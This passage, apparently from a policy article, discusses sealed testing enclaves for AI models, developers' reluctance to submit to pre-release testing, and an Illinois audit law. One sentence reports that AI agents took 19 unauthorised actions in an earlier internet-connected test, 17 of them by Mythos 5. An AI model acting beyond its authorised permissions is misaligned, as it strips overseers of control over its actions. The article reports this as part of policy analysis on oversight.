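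Supporters of enclaves can reply that better protection gives developers one less reason to refuse testing. In an earlier test with internet access, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic later paused some outside cyber evaluations. A sealed machine with a simulated network might ease concerns about such actions. It would not persuade a developer that prefers not to be tested or wants to keep a model away from foreign governments.

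The duty has to come from law or contract. Illinois has created one for large developers, and at least one of them, OpenAI, endorsed the act, according to Crowell & Moring. But the auditor required by the act checks compliance once a year, possibly months after a model's release, so an Illinois audit would not provide the pre-release access that the British institute wanted.
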